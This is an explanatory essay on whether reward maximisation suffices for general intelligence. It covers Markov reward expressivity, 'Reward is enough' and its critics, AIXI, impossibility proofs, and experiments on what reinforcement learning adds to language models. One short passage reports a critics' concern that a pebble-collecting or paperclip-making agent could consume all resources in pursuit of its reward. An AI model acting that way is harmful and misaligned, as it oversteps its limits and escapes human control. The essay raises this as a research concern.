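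The next point of dispute is whether a sensible goal could break one of these axioms. Suppose a taxi must average no more than one scratched bumper per 100 trips, and should otherwise be as quick as possible. The slow route takes 30 minutes and causes 1 scratch per 100 trips, while the fast route takes 10 minutes and causes 1.5, so the taxi must take the slow route. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi takes its chosen route or a third route, which takes 40 minutes and never causes a scratch. Choosing the slow route now gives an average of 35 minutes and 0.5 scratches per 100 trips, and choosing the fast route gives 25 minutes and 0.75 scratches. Both meet the limit, so the taxi should choose the fast route. Adding the same third route to both options has reversed its preference, which breaks independence.

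Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a more abstract example, and conclude that such constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. A regulator might disagree, because limits on averages are common in law and engineering. Completeness is also open to doubt. Someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy, which is different from finding them equally good. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without this condition.

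Evidence that people choose irrationally is a weaker objection to the hypothesis. A person can have a consistent goal and still pursue it badly, so inconsistent choices do not prove that no reward could express the goal. The theorem is of limited help for writing a reward. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing one from a ranking that meets the conditions, but somebody has to supply the ranking first.

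### A task with no Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks in some environments. In one of the paper's definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible total and every other policy earns less.

An example with two rooms shows why. Each room has a left button and a right button, and pressing either one takes the agent to the other room. The agent starts in room 0, and its policy fixes which button it presses in each room. The task is to press the same button in both rooms, so "always left" and "always right" are acceptable and the two mixed policies are not.

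Suppose a reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal. The agent visits both rooms, so left and right must both be optimal choices in each room. A policy that presses left in room 0 and right in room 1 is therefore also optimal, and so is its opposite. No reward can make both consistent policies optimal without making the mixed ones optimal too.

The algebra gives a slightly stronger result. Let r₀(a) be the reward for pressing button a in room 0, and r₁(b) the reward for pressing b in room 1. The agent alternates between the rooms, so the policy's total is

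V(a, b) = (r₀(a) + γr₁(b))/(1 − γ²)

Each of the four rewards appears once in the totals of the consistent policies and once in the totals of the mixed ones. It follows that

V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left)

Both consistent policies therefore cannot beat both mixed ones, even if the task allows the two consistent policies to have different totals.

Abel and colleagues' own two-state example reverses this one, with the mixed policies as the acceptable ones. They also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, which no Markov reward can express for the same reason. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it contains every way of choosing among the optimal actions in each state. No Markov reward can therefore make playing rock,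 paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

The consistency task breaks the fifth of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, which allows an earlier experience to weaken or cancel a preference between two continuations but not to reverse it. The task requires a reversal, because the better continuation is left after a left press in room 0 and right after a right press.

Including the last button pressed in the state, along with the room, solves the problem, because the reward can then be 1 for pressing the same button again. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always presses left, or always presses right, earns 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and the mixed policies earn nothing. Bowling and colleagues cite follow-up work by Abel and others that similarly resolves the two-state example by constructing a new state.

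Richer states make learning harder, because the number of possible histories grows quickly. After 20 presses of two buttons there are more than a million, and a learner cannot try them all. This matters less for a language model working on a single problem, because its state already includes the text it has written so far, and a checking program can base the reward on the whole answer. Tasks like the two-room one are therefore weak evidence against the training that developers use now.

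Estimating how common such tasks are is harder. In small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about. More important for a general system, they also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write one.

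Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list several ways of describing goals that can express more than Markov rewards can, including temporal logic formulas and objectives that take account of risk. They restate the 2021 theorem as though every finite environment had a task that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward can single out any set of actions. They say Markov rewards remain standard despite these limits because these rewards make it easy to calculate the long-run value of a choice, a calculation that many planning and learning algorithms rely on.

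### From one reward to many abilities

*Reward is enough*, published in *Artificial Intelligence* by Silver, Singh, Sutton and a fourth DeepMind researcher in 2021, makes a much stronger claim than the reward hypothesis. It proposes that all the abilities that make up intelligence can be understood as ways for an agent to earn more reward in its environment. The paper notes that almost any behaviour can be produced by a reward chosen to fit it. Its bolder claim is that abilities such as perception, language and social skill would appear without being rewarded specifically, because a simple reward in a complicated world is hard to maximise without them.

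The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. It must recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Reducing hunger alone therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. By the same argument, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need language to predict a mess from conversation, and tact to persuade children to make less of one. The choice of reward may hardly matter, since even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to study tides, use vehicles, recruit helpers and found a company.

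The argument has three steps:

1. Some environments are so rich that an agent can earn a high reward only if it has many abilities.
2. An agent that does earn a high reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
3. A powerful enough agent that learns by trial and error will, in practice, come to earn a high reward there.

The first step is plausible for the natural world, although it depends on how high the reward has to be. Bacteria reproduce very successfully without language, and an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might do quite well with just a bucket. The second step follows from the first almost by definition. The third step is the one that matters for building AI, and Silver and colleagues call it a conjecture. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they allow that a good agent might use algorithms nobody has discovered yet.

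The best evidence in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of them together, including opening moves that were new to human players. This shows that one reward can produce several skills within a game. However, Go has fixed rules and a computer can play it millions of times, while an animal such as a squirrel has to learn within one lifetime.

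Silver and colleagues also argue that prediction and imitation are not enough on their own. A system that only predicts what will happen has no principle for choosing what to do. A system that imitates people is largely limited to what people have already done, just as many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would not show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. These objections don't apply to systems that start with imitation and then learn from reward, as today's leading models do.

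The hypothesis also allows for knowledge that the agent did not learn from reward. A newborn gazelle has to flee from a lion before it can learn about lions, and Silver and colleagues accept that evolution or a designer must supply such knowledge. A language model's pretraining could play a similar role. Allowing for such knowledge makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less informative about how much reward contributes to intelligence.

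### Objections to the hypothesis

Critics attacked the paper soon after it appeared. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called its claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it rested on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. He is largely right about the words "can be understood as", because an observer can describe nearly any behaviour as maximising some reward, so no observation could refute that part. The conjecture about learning is easier to test, because researchers can train agents on a simple reward in a complex environment and see which abilities appear. Successes can support the conjecture, but a supporter could blame a failure on a poor algorithm or an environment that was not rich enough, and the conjecture does not specify how much repeated failure would count against it.

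Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number can carry it. An intelligent agent has several goals that conflict, they argue, and should receive a separate score for each. One of their reasons concerns the weighted sums that often combine goals. Suppose three policies have these scores for speed and safety:

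| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If speed has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the balanced policy always scores 4. The fast policy scores 10w and the careful one scores 10(1 − w), so at least one of them always scores 5 or more. No choice of weights therefore makes the balanced policy the best, even if it is the only one anybody would want.

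The example rules out weighted sums, but a single number can be calculated in other ways. If the reward at the end of an attempt is the lower of the two scores, the balanced policy gets 4 and the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues also give a harder case, strict priorities, where any improvement in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed. No single number can represent this exactly. A very large weight on safety comes close, but the agent would still accept some tiny probability of harm for a big enough gain in speed. Strict priorities violate the continuity condition, so whether they refute the reward hypothesis depends on whether they count as rational.

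Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which work over different periods, and the value the brain gives food rises and falls with hunger. But a single reward is compatible with changing values, because it can depend on the state of the body. How animals work is also weak evidence about what is possible. Vamplew and colleagues themselves say that evolution optimises for one thing, reproductive success, and that it produced animals with many drives. They concede that an artificial agent with one external reward might also develop several internal ones, but reply that designing them in would be more practical. A system with separate scores could also adapt faster when its priorities change, since it would already have learned about each goal.

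This turns much of their objection into one about good design. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides on the paper, suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better slogan. Finding that goals need several numbers rather than one would not refute that version of the claim.

Vamplew and colleagues also object that pursuing a single reward would be an unacceptably dangerous way to create AGI, even if it worked. They compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. If they are right, the possibility that reward is enough is itself a reason to worry about control.

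Vacslav Glukhov made a broader objection in 2022. He traced the hypothesis to economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and punishment. He argued that this picture leaves out much of what intelligent creatures do. Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They note that strict behaviourism avoided talk of what goes on inside the mind, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent can build and use internal states such as memories and predictions. This answers the charge of behaviourism but leaves open whether curiosity, play or the choice of new goals always serves some further reward. Roitblat's complaint applies here too, because a supporter can always propose a reward that they might serve.

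### An ideal agent that nobody can build

A reward can be enough in principle but give an agent no practical help in finding the behaviour that maximises it. For example, a lock with a 20-digit code might give a reward of 1 when it opens and 0 otherwise. Any agent that maximises this reward opens the lock, but finding the code by trial and error would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average, or nearly 1,600 years at a billion attempts per second.

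Legg and Hutter's measure, the weighted sum of expected rewards over all computable environments, allows the same separation for intelligence in general. Hutter had earlier described an agent, AIXI, that would achieve the highest possible score. At each step it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards.
2. It discards the programs whose output does not match what it has experienced so far.
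3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights, on the assumption that it will also choose well later.

If only two programs remained, with lengths of 10 and 13 bits, AIXI would give the shorter one eight times as much weight, or a probability of 8/9. AIXI has no separate parts for perception, language or planning, and needs no human examples. It would predict and plan in any computable world because earning reward requires both.

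No computer can run AIXI. There is no general way to tell whether a program will eventually produce an output or run forever, so the second step might never finish. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed time. The work per step still roughly doubles with every bit of permitted length, and at 1,000 bits there are about 10³⁰¹ programs. AIXI's behaviour also depends on the programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices of language can make AIXI behave very badly. For example, it may never explore because it assigns a very high probability to disaster after any change of course.

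AIXI supports the claim that reward is enough in principle, but only if intelligence is defined as collecting reward. It also has no trained parameters and does not use gradient descent, so its theoretical success is no evidence that neural networks could approach it. Silver and colleagues distinguish such "incomputable" frameworks from their own subject, which is agents that have limited memory and must act in real time, in one environment. They offer examples and a conjecture about these agents. Silver and Sutton's later paper on the "era of experience" proposes richer rewards but gives no guarantee.

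### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

Some critics claim to have proved that human-level AI is out of reach. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

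Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns learning from examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The learner has to find a program, within a size limit, that responds as a person would. The program only has to do better than chance, by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. They prove that even this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one in decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

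The proof works by reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues take a learning problem that other researchers have shown to be hard and present its data as though they were situations and human responses. A fast learner of human behaviour would then also solve the hard problem. Neerlandistiek (2024), a short account of the work, adds the important qualification that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

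Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), found a gap between this proof and its conclusion. The examples come from human behaviour in the informal part of van Rooij and colleagues' paper, but the proof lets them come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, which leaves open whether some fast method can learn from human behaviour.

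A method that could learn from every kind of data would have to break good encryption. A short program can scramble messages with a secret key, and if the encryption is good, nobody can learn to reproduce its output from examples in a reasonable time. Human behaviour is very complicated, but there is no reason to think it resembles the output of a cipher. Language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance, which would be surprising if ordinary human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that predicting text involves much less than human cognition, and that success at one level of complexity does not guarantee success at higher ones.

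Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a mathematically precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for the biases of actual learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

Even a repaired proof would apply most directly to learning by imitating people. An agent that learns from reward might solve the same problems differently from people. To extend the result to reward, someone would have to show that finding any competent behaviour is as hard as finding human behaviour.

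Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for impossibility on different grounds. They hold that people, and the processes that exhibit intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. In their view, real environments are open-ended and "non-ergodic", so even a very long record of the past may be a poor guide to the future. They reject the reply that neural networks can approximate any function.

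That reply is weaker than it sounds. The theorems concern continuous functions over a limited range of inputs, and they guarantee only that a large enough network with suitable weights exists. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights or that developers will have the right data. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument is also incomplete, because a machine could match human performance without being an accurate model of a human being, much as an aircraft flies without being a model of a bird. Unpredictable environments are a problem for people too, who cope imperfectly by noticing surprises and adjusting. An impossibility proof would have to show that no machine could do the same.

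Theory therefore leaves open how much experience and computing power a learner would need to become generally intelligent in the real world. A low enough upper limit on these requirements would show that present methods can produce general intelligence, and a high enough lower limit would show that they cannot. Proving either would require a mathematical description of what makes the real world easier to learn than the worst case, which nobody has yet produced. Theory also does not establish whether a system would need every human ability before it could cause serious harm.

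## Experiments on what reward training adds

Theory does not settle how capable a learner can become, so researchers compare language models before and after reinforcement learning. Models nearly always do better after this training on problems like those they practised on. The training may have given the model a new ability or made it use an existing one more reliably. If training only ever improves reliability, reward cannot supply anything that pretraining left out, which would support the argument's claim about missing components.

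### Counting the problems a model can solve

The share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt cannot separate these explanations. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its score on a test is the average over all the problems. Suppose a base model solves every one of 100 problems 2 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99 percent. A trained model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40 has 60 percent on both measures. Someone who wants one good answer should use the trained model, although the base model can eventually solve more of the problems.

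Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually make a larger number, n, count the c correct answers, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 3 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53 percent.

Luck can inflate pass@k when k is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. A language model also gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would write any solution. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the comparison allows.

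### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained a version of each with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The base and trained versions got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

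The trained versions did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and image questions.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it at intervals on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection (all scores are percentages):

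| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the practised problems but by only 3.2 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by 4.4. Much of the later training apparently taught the model how to solve the 2,000 practised problems in particular. A larger and more varied set might have done less damage, so the table is better evidence about this training run than about reward in general.

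Base models do not always score higher at large k. When Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, the model trained with Reinforce++ reached a pass@256 of 69.7 percent on the new problems, against 69.1 percent for the base model. That is a difference of about five problems, which is too small to show a new ability.

Several further checks support the main finding. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On part of a programming test, the base model solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had written at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 hard questions from a test of school arithmetic. They also found that the base model gave a fairly high probability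 to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

Yue and colleagues got a different result from distillation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. They conclude that a stronger teacher can pass on new ways of reasoning, whereas reward training stays within the limits of the base model. However, DeepSeek-R1 developed much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning on a far larger base model, so the experiment shows only that the small model could learn more than it had learned from rewards on its own attempts.

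Yue and colleagues attribute this to the model practising only on answers it writes itself. At every step it chooses from many thousands of tokens, and most unusual choices produce nonsense, which receives no reward. AlphaZero started without pretrained tendencies, chose among far fewer moves, and kept finding new strategies. The limit, if it is one, therefore comes from how language models explore. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment could overcome it.

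### Training that widens the range

Prolonged reinforcement learning may increase the range of problems a model can solve. Liu and colleagues reported this result in their 2025 ProRL experiments, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites. The large gains came mostly on tasks where the base model had rarely succeeded.

Cheng and colleagues' own experiments fit this pattern. They trained Qwen3-14B and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the BoxNet puzzle, though, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Because the same training run narrowed the range of problems the model could solve on some tasks and widened it on others, training length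 cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of training problems also matters. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming test.

A rise in pass@1024 still does not prove that the model learned anything new. Suppose a base model already uses the right method for a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts, which gives a pass@1024 of about 10 percent. If training makes the model use that method 20 times as often, pass@1024 rises to about 87 percent.

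Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process, in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reward makes strategies that worked on the training problems more common and others rarer, while keeping the base model's relative preferences among those that worked. The range widens if a new task needs a rare strategy that training favoured, and shrinks if it needs one that training suppressed. The proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, including that training can't add new strategies. They therefore show that reweighting could produce both results, but they don't rule out other effects in real models.

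Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from each version of Qwen, then used a language model to sort the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all the base model's answers compared each pair of occurrences directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster on long lists. Sixteen answers are a small sample, though. A method that the base model uses 2 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 72 percent of the time.

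There is a stronger case that reward training adds new combinations of existing skills. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that a base model is often better at checking an answer than at producing one. Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for repeatedly proposing an answer, checking it and trying again within one solution. If each proposal has a 10 percent chance of being right and the checks are perfect, 20 rounds produce a correct answer 88 percent of the time. A base model that continues to another round only a fifth of the time would reach 20 rounds about once in 20 trillion attempts, so no practical number of samples would show such a long solution, even though the model has every skill it requires.

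Reliability can have a similar effect on long tasks. If any mistake makes the whole task fail, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task about 37 percent of the time. This would look like a new ability to anyone who saw only the finished work, although the model could already do each step.

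The results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. On the kinds of mathematics problems that the base model can often solve given enough attempts, training in these experiments mostly makes success more reliable, with some loss of variety. Where the base model rarely succeeds, or where success needs a long chain of steps, training can enable solutions that the base model would not produce in any realistic number of attempts. None of these experiments shows that reward training can create a skill with no visible precursor in the base model. The experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, and mostly involved single answers rather than long sessions with tools.

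### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Training can raise a model's score even when the reward carries no information about whether its answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on the correct answer. Random rewards often failed to improve other model families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2.

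Shao and colleagues traced the effect partly to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solution as a computer program, without running it, and is more accurate when it answers this way. With spurious rewards, the share of answers in this style rose from 65 to over 90 percent. Nathan Lambert, who also worked on the paper, adds in the Interconnects article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that accuracy rose along with the use of code during training.

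Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because GRPO limits each update. Suppose a token's probability can rise or fall by at most a fifth in one update. A token at 90 percent would have to reach 108 percent to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so the limit only blocks downward pushes, at 72 percent. A token at 2 percent can hit the limit in both directions, at 2.4 and 1.6 percent. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so blocking only the downward pushes makes already common choices become more likely.

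Other researchers explain the gains differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that limited updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, the presence of test questions in the pretraining data, which would let training bring back memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for memorisation and tries to locate the network layers responsible. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the explanation being tested.

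Under all these explanations, the random reward did not teach the model mathematics. This weakens many claims about new training methods, because researchers have often tested the methods on Qwen alone. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose another basic check, which takes almost no effort, that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model gets a few worked examples in the prompt. Correct rewards were still useful, since they added 7.7 points more than random ones and worked on models for which random ones did not.

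### How much information a reward carries

If reward mainly selects among existing abilities, one reason may be that it carries very little information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this case in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and Ord estimates that a token still provides about 3 bits once the model can predict text well. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole rollout. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average information in bits is

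H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed, but only 0.08 bits when 1 percent do, because failure is then no surprise.

With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For tasks that take an agent a million tokens, it would provide about 3 million times less. Cheng and colleagues' training run had 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million rollouts in total. A pass-or-fail reward for all of them would carry at most 200 kilobytes of information. By Ord's estimate, pretraining gets about as much from a few novels.

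Ord points out that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit could raise the limit for reward. He also grants that knowing whether a task succeeded may be worth more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He guesses that the shortage of information reduces breadth more than depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at one game, but learning one usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining on text taught language models thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, and Ord expects less of this unplanned learning as developers rely more on reward.

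Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, replied in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay he calls speculative. He accepts the count of bits but thinks the few that a reward provides are the useful ones. Most of what pretraining teaches about a text has no bearing on whether a solution works, so it is noise for the task. A reward concerns only success, and it can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten steps, which he says would be almost impossible with pretraining.

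Millidge supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. He says fine-tuning works less well, even though it gives a signal at every token. The comparison is suggestive, but the difference could also arise because such fine-tuning discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO also trains on them.

A second reply is that small, sparse updates may help a model keep old abilities. Millidge discussed this in September 2026 with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. Patel published the conversation as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to Zhang's Chinese report of it, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small rounds of fine-tuning.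 Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of these abilities but can add only a little knowledge.

The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives a reason for the small changes. A model that learns from its own samples tends to find a high-reward solution close to where it started. Fine-tuning on text the model didn't write has no such tendency. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Gemma on another model's solutions made it worse at every kind of task outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning had mixed effects. Reward training still caused some forgetting.

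Reward training is not a substitute for pretraining in either reply. Millidge says reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch because that would take far too many bits. In the September conversation, he estimated that midtraining takes a model about 80 percent of the way to where it ends up after reward training. By that estimate, much of the result depends on whoever supplies the midtraining data.

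Arguments about information have also misled experts before. Schulman recalled that in OpenAI's early days, some people expected next-token prediction to fail because they thought the important parts of a text made up so little of the loss that noise would hide them. Pretraining worked despite this concern, which is much the same as the reason Millidge now gives in favour of reward.

### Gains from more computing power

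Khatri and colleagues studied how far additional reinforcement learning raises a model's score in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and repeated this every 100 steps. The results fitted an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later revisions cover this work, writes as

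r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, r₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if a model starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, with B at 1 and C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours, it reaches 40 percent after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50 percent after 3,000, 56 percent after 9,000 and 58.6 percent after 27,000. Each tripling takes three times as much additional computing power as the last, and the gains soon become much smaller.

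The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A developer can fit the curve to a short run and predict the result of a longer one. The fit also separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help a model reach it sooner. Using a larger model had the biggest effect. According to the survey, a model with 16 expert networks outperformed an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

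No pass rate can exceed 100 percent, so every successful method levels off on a fixed test, and a flattening curve does not by itself mean that reward training is nearing its limit. The ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one kind of problem, and developers can change all three. DeepSeek, for example, improved its September 2026 model with better tasks rather than a new algorithm. Khatri and colleagues tested their model on problems of the same kind as its training problems, so their curves cannot predict its performance on other kinds. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves, as well as straight lines against the logarithm of computing power. How well either predicted later performance varied with the training mixture and the subject of the test.

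### Transfer to other tasks

For reward training to produce a general system, training on tasks that a program can check would have to help with tasks that a program can't check. Transfer is uneven even among tasks that have right answers. Cheng and colleagues found that, after the same mathematics training, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many tests of other subjects. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help everywhere. Success in mathematics was therefore a poor guide to results in other subjects. One would expect this if Ord were right about breadth, but the theory of strategies also predicts uneven transfer.

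DeepSeek-R1's training gave slight evidence that rewarding reasoning also improves responses to open-ended requests. The model's user-preference score rose slightly in the stage that rewarded only reasoning, but far more in the later stage that also rewarded preference.

In the September conversation, Schulman said that training on checkable tasks does carry over to less checkable ones, and that nobody had a strong reason to expect this beforehand. Millidge said there that this kind of generalisation already appears in practice. He was more cautious in his July essay, where he argued that neither reward training nor pretraining generalises very far, and that pretraining only seems to because its text covers so much. Both positions can hold if training transfers only to closely related tasks. Developers could then still make a broad system by building training tasks for a very large number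 of skills. All three men help to build such models and have seen results that outsiders have not, but they gave impressions rather than measurements.

O'Neill said that a series of narrow gains could look like general progress. On a single task, he said, a model's pass rate may jump from 0.5 to 90 percent, but when a developer averages dozens of tasks that jump at different times, the combined score rises smoothly. He also said that models trained on tasks of one length become better at longer ones. To distinguish general improvement from a series of narrow gains, researchers would have to test models on tasks unlike any in their training, but the largest developers do not publish which tasks they trained on.

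Schulman also said that after reinforcement learning, models reuse the same themes and character names in their stories, a drawback that tests with right answers do not measure. Yue and colleagues measured the same loss of variety in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. No such program exists for stories to show whether the gains from training justify the loss.

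## Experiments on learning after deployment and from little data

Reward training, like pretraining, normally ends before a model reaches its users. The remaining gaps that sceptics name most often are that a released model does not keep what it learns, because its parameters stay fixed, and that training a model takes far more examples than teaching a person.

Sutton considers the first gap so basic that he dislikes the term "continual learning", since in his view all learning is continual. He told Sequoia Capital that nobody could claim to get PhD-level expertise from a system that has stopped learning. His co-founder Javed doesn't object to pretraining or post-training, only to ending the learning there. Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and has since founded Core Automation. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*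 quotes him as saying that there "isn't a very good mechanism for a model to update its beliefs" after it fails. Models often recover from a mistake within a session, so his complaint applies best to what they retain afterwards.

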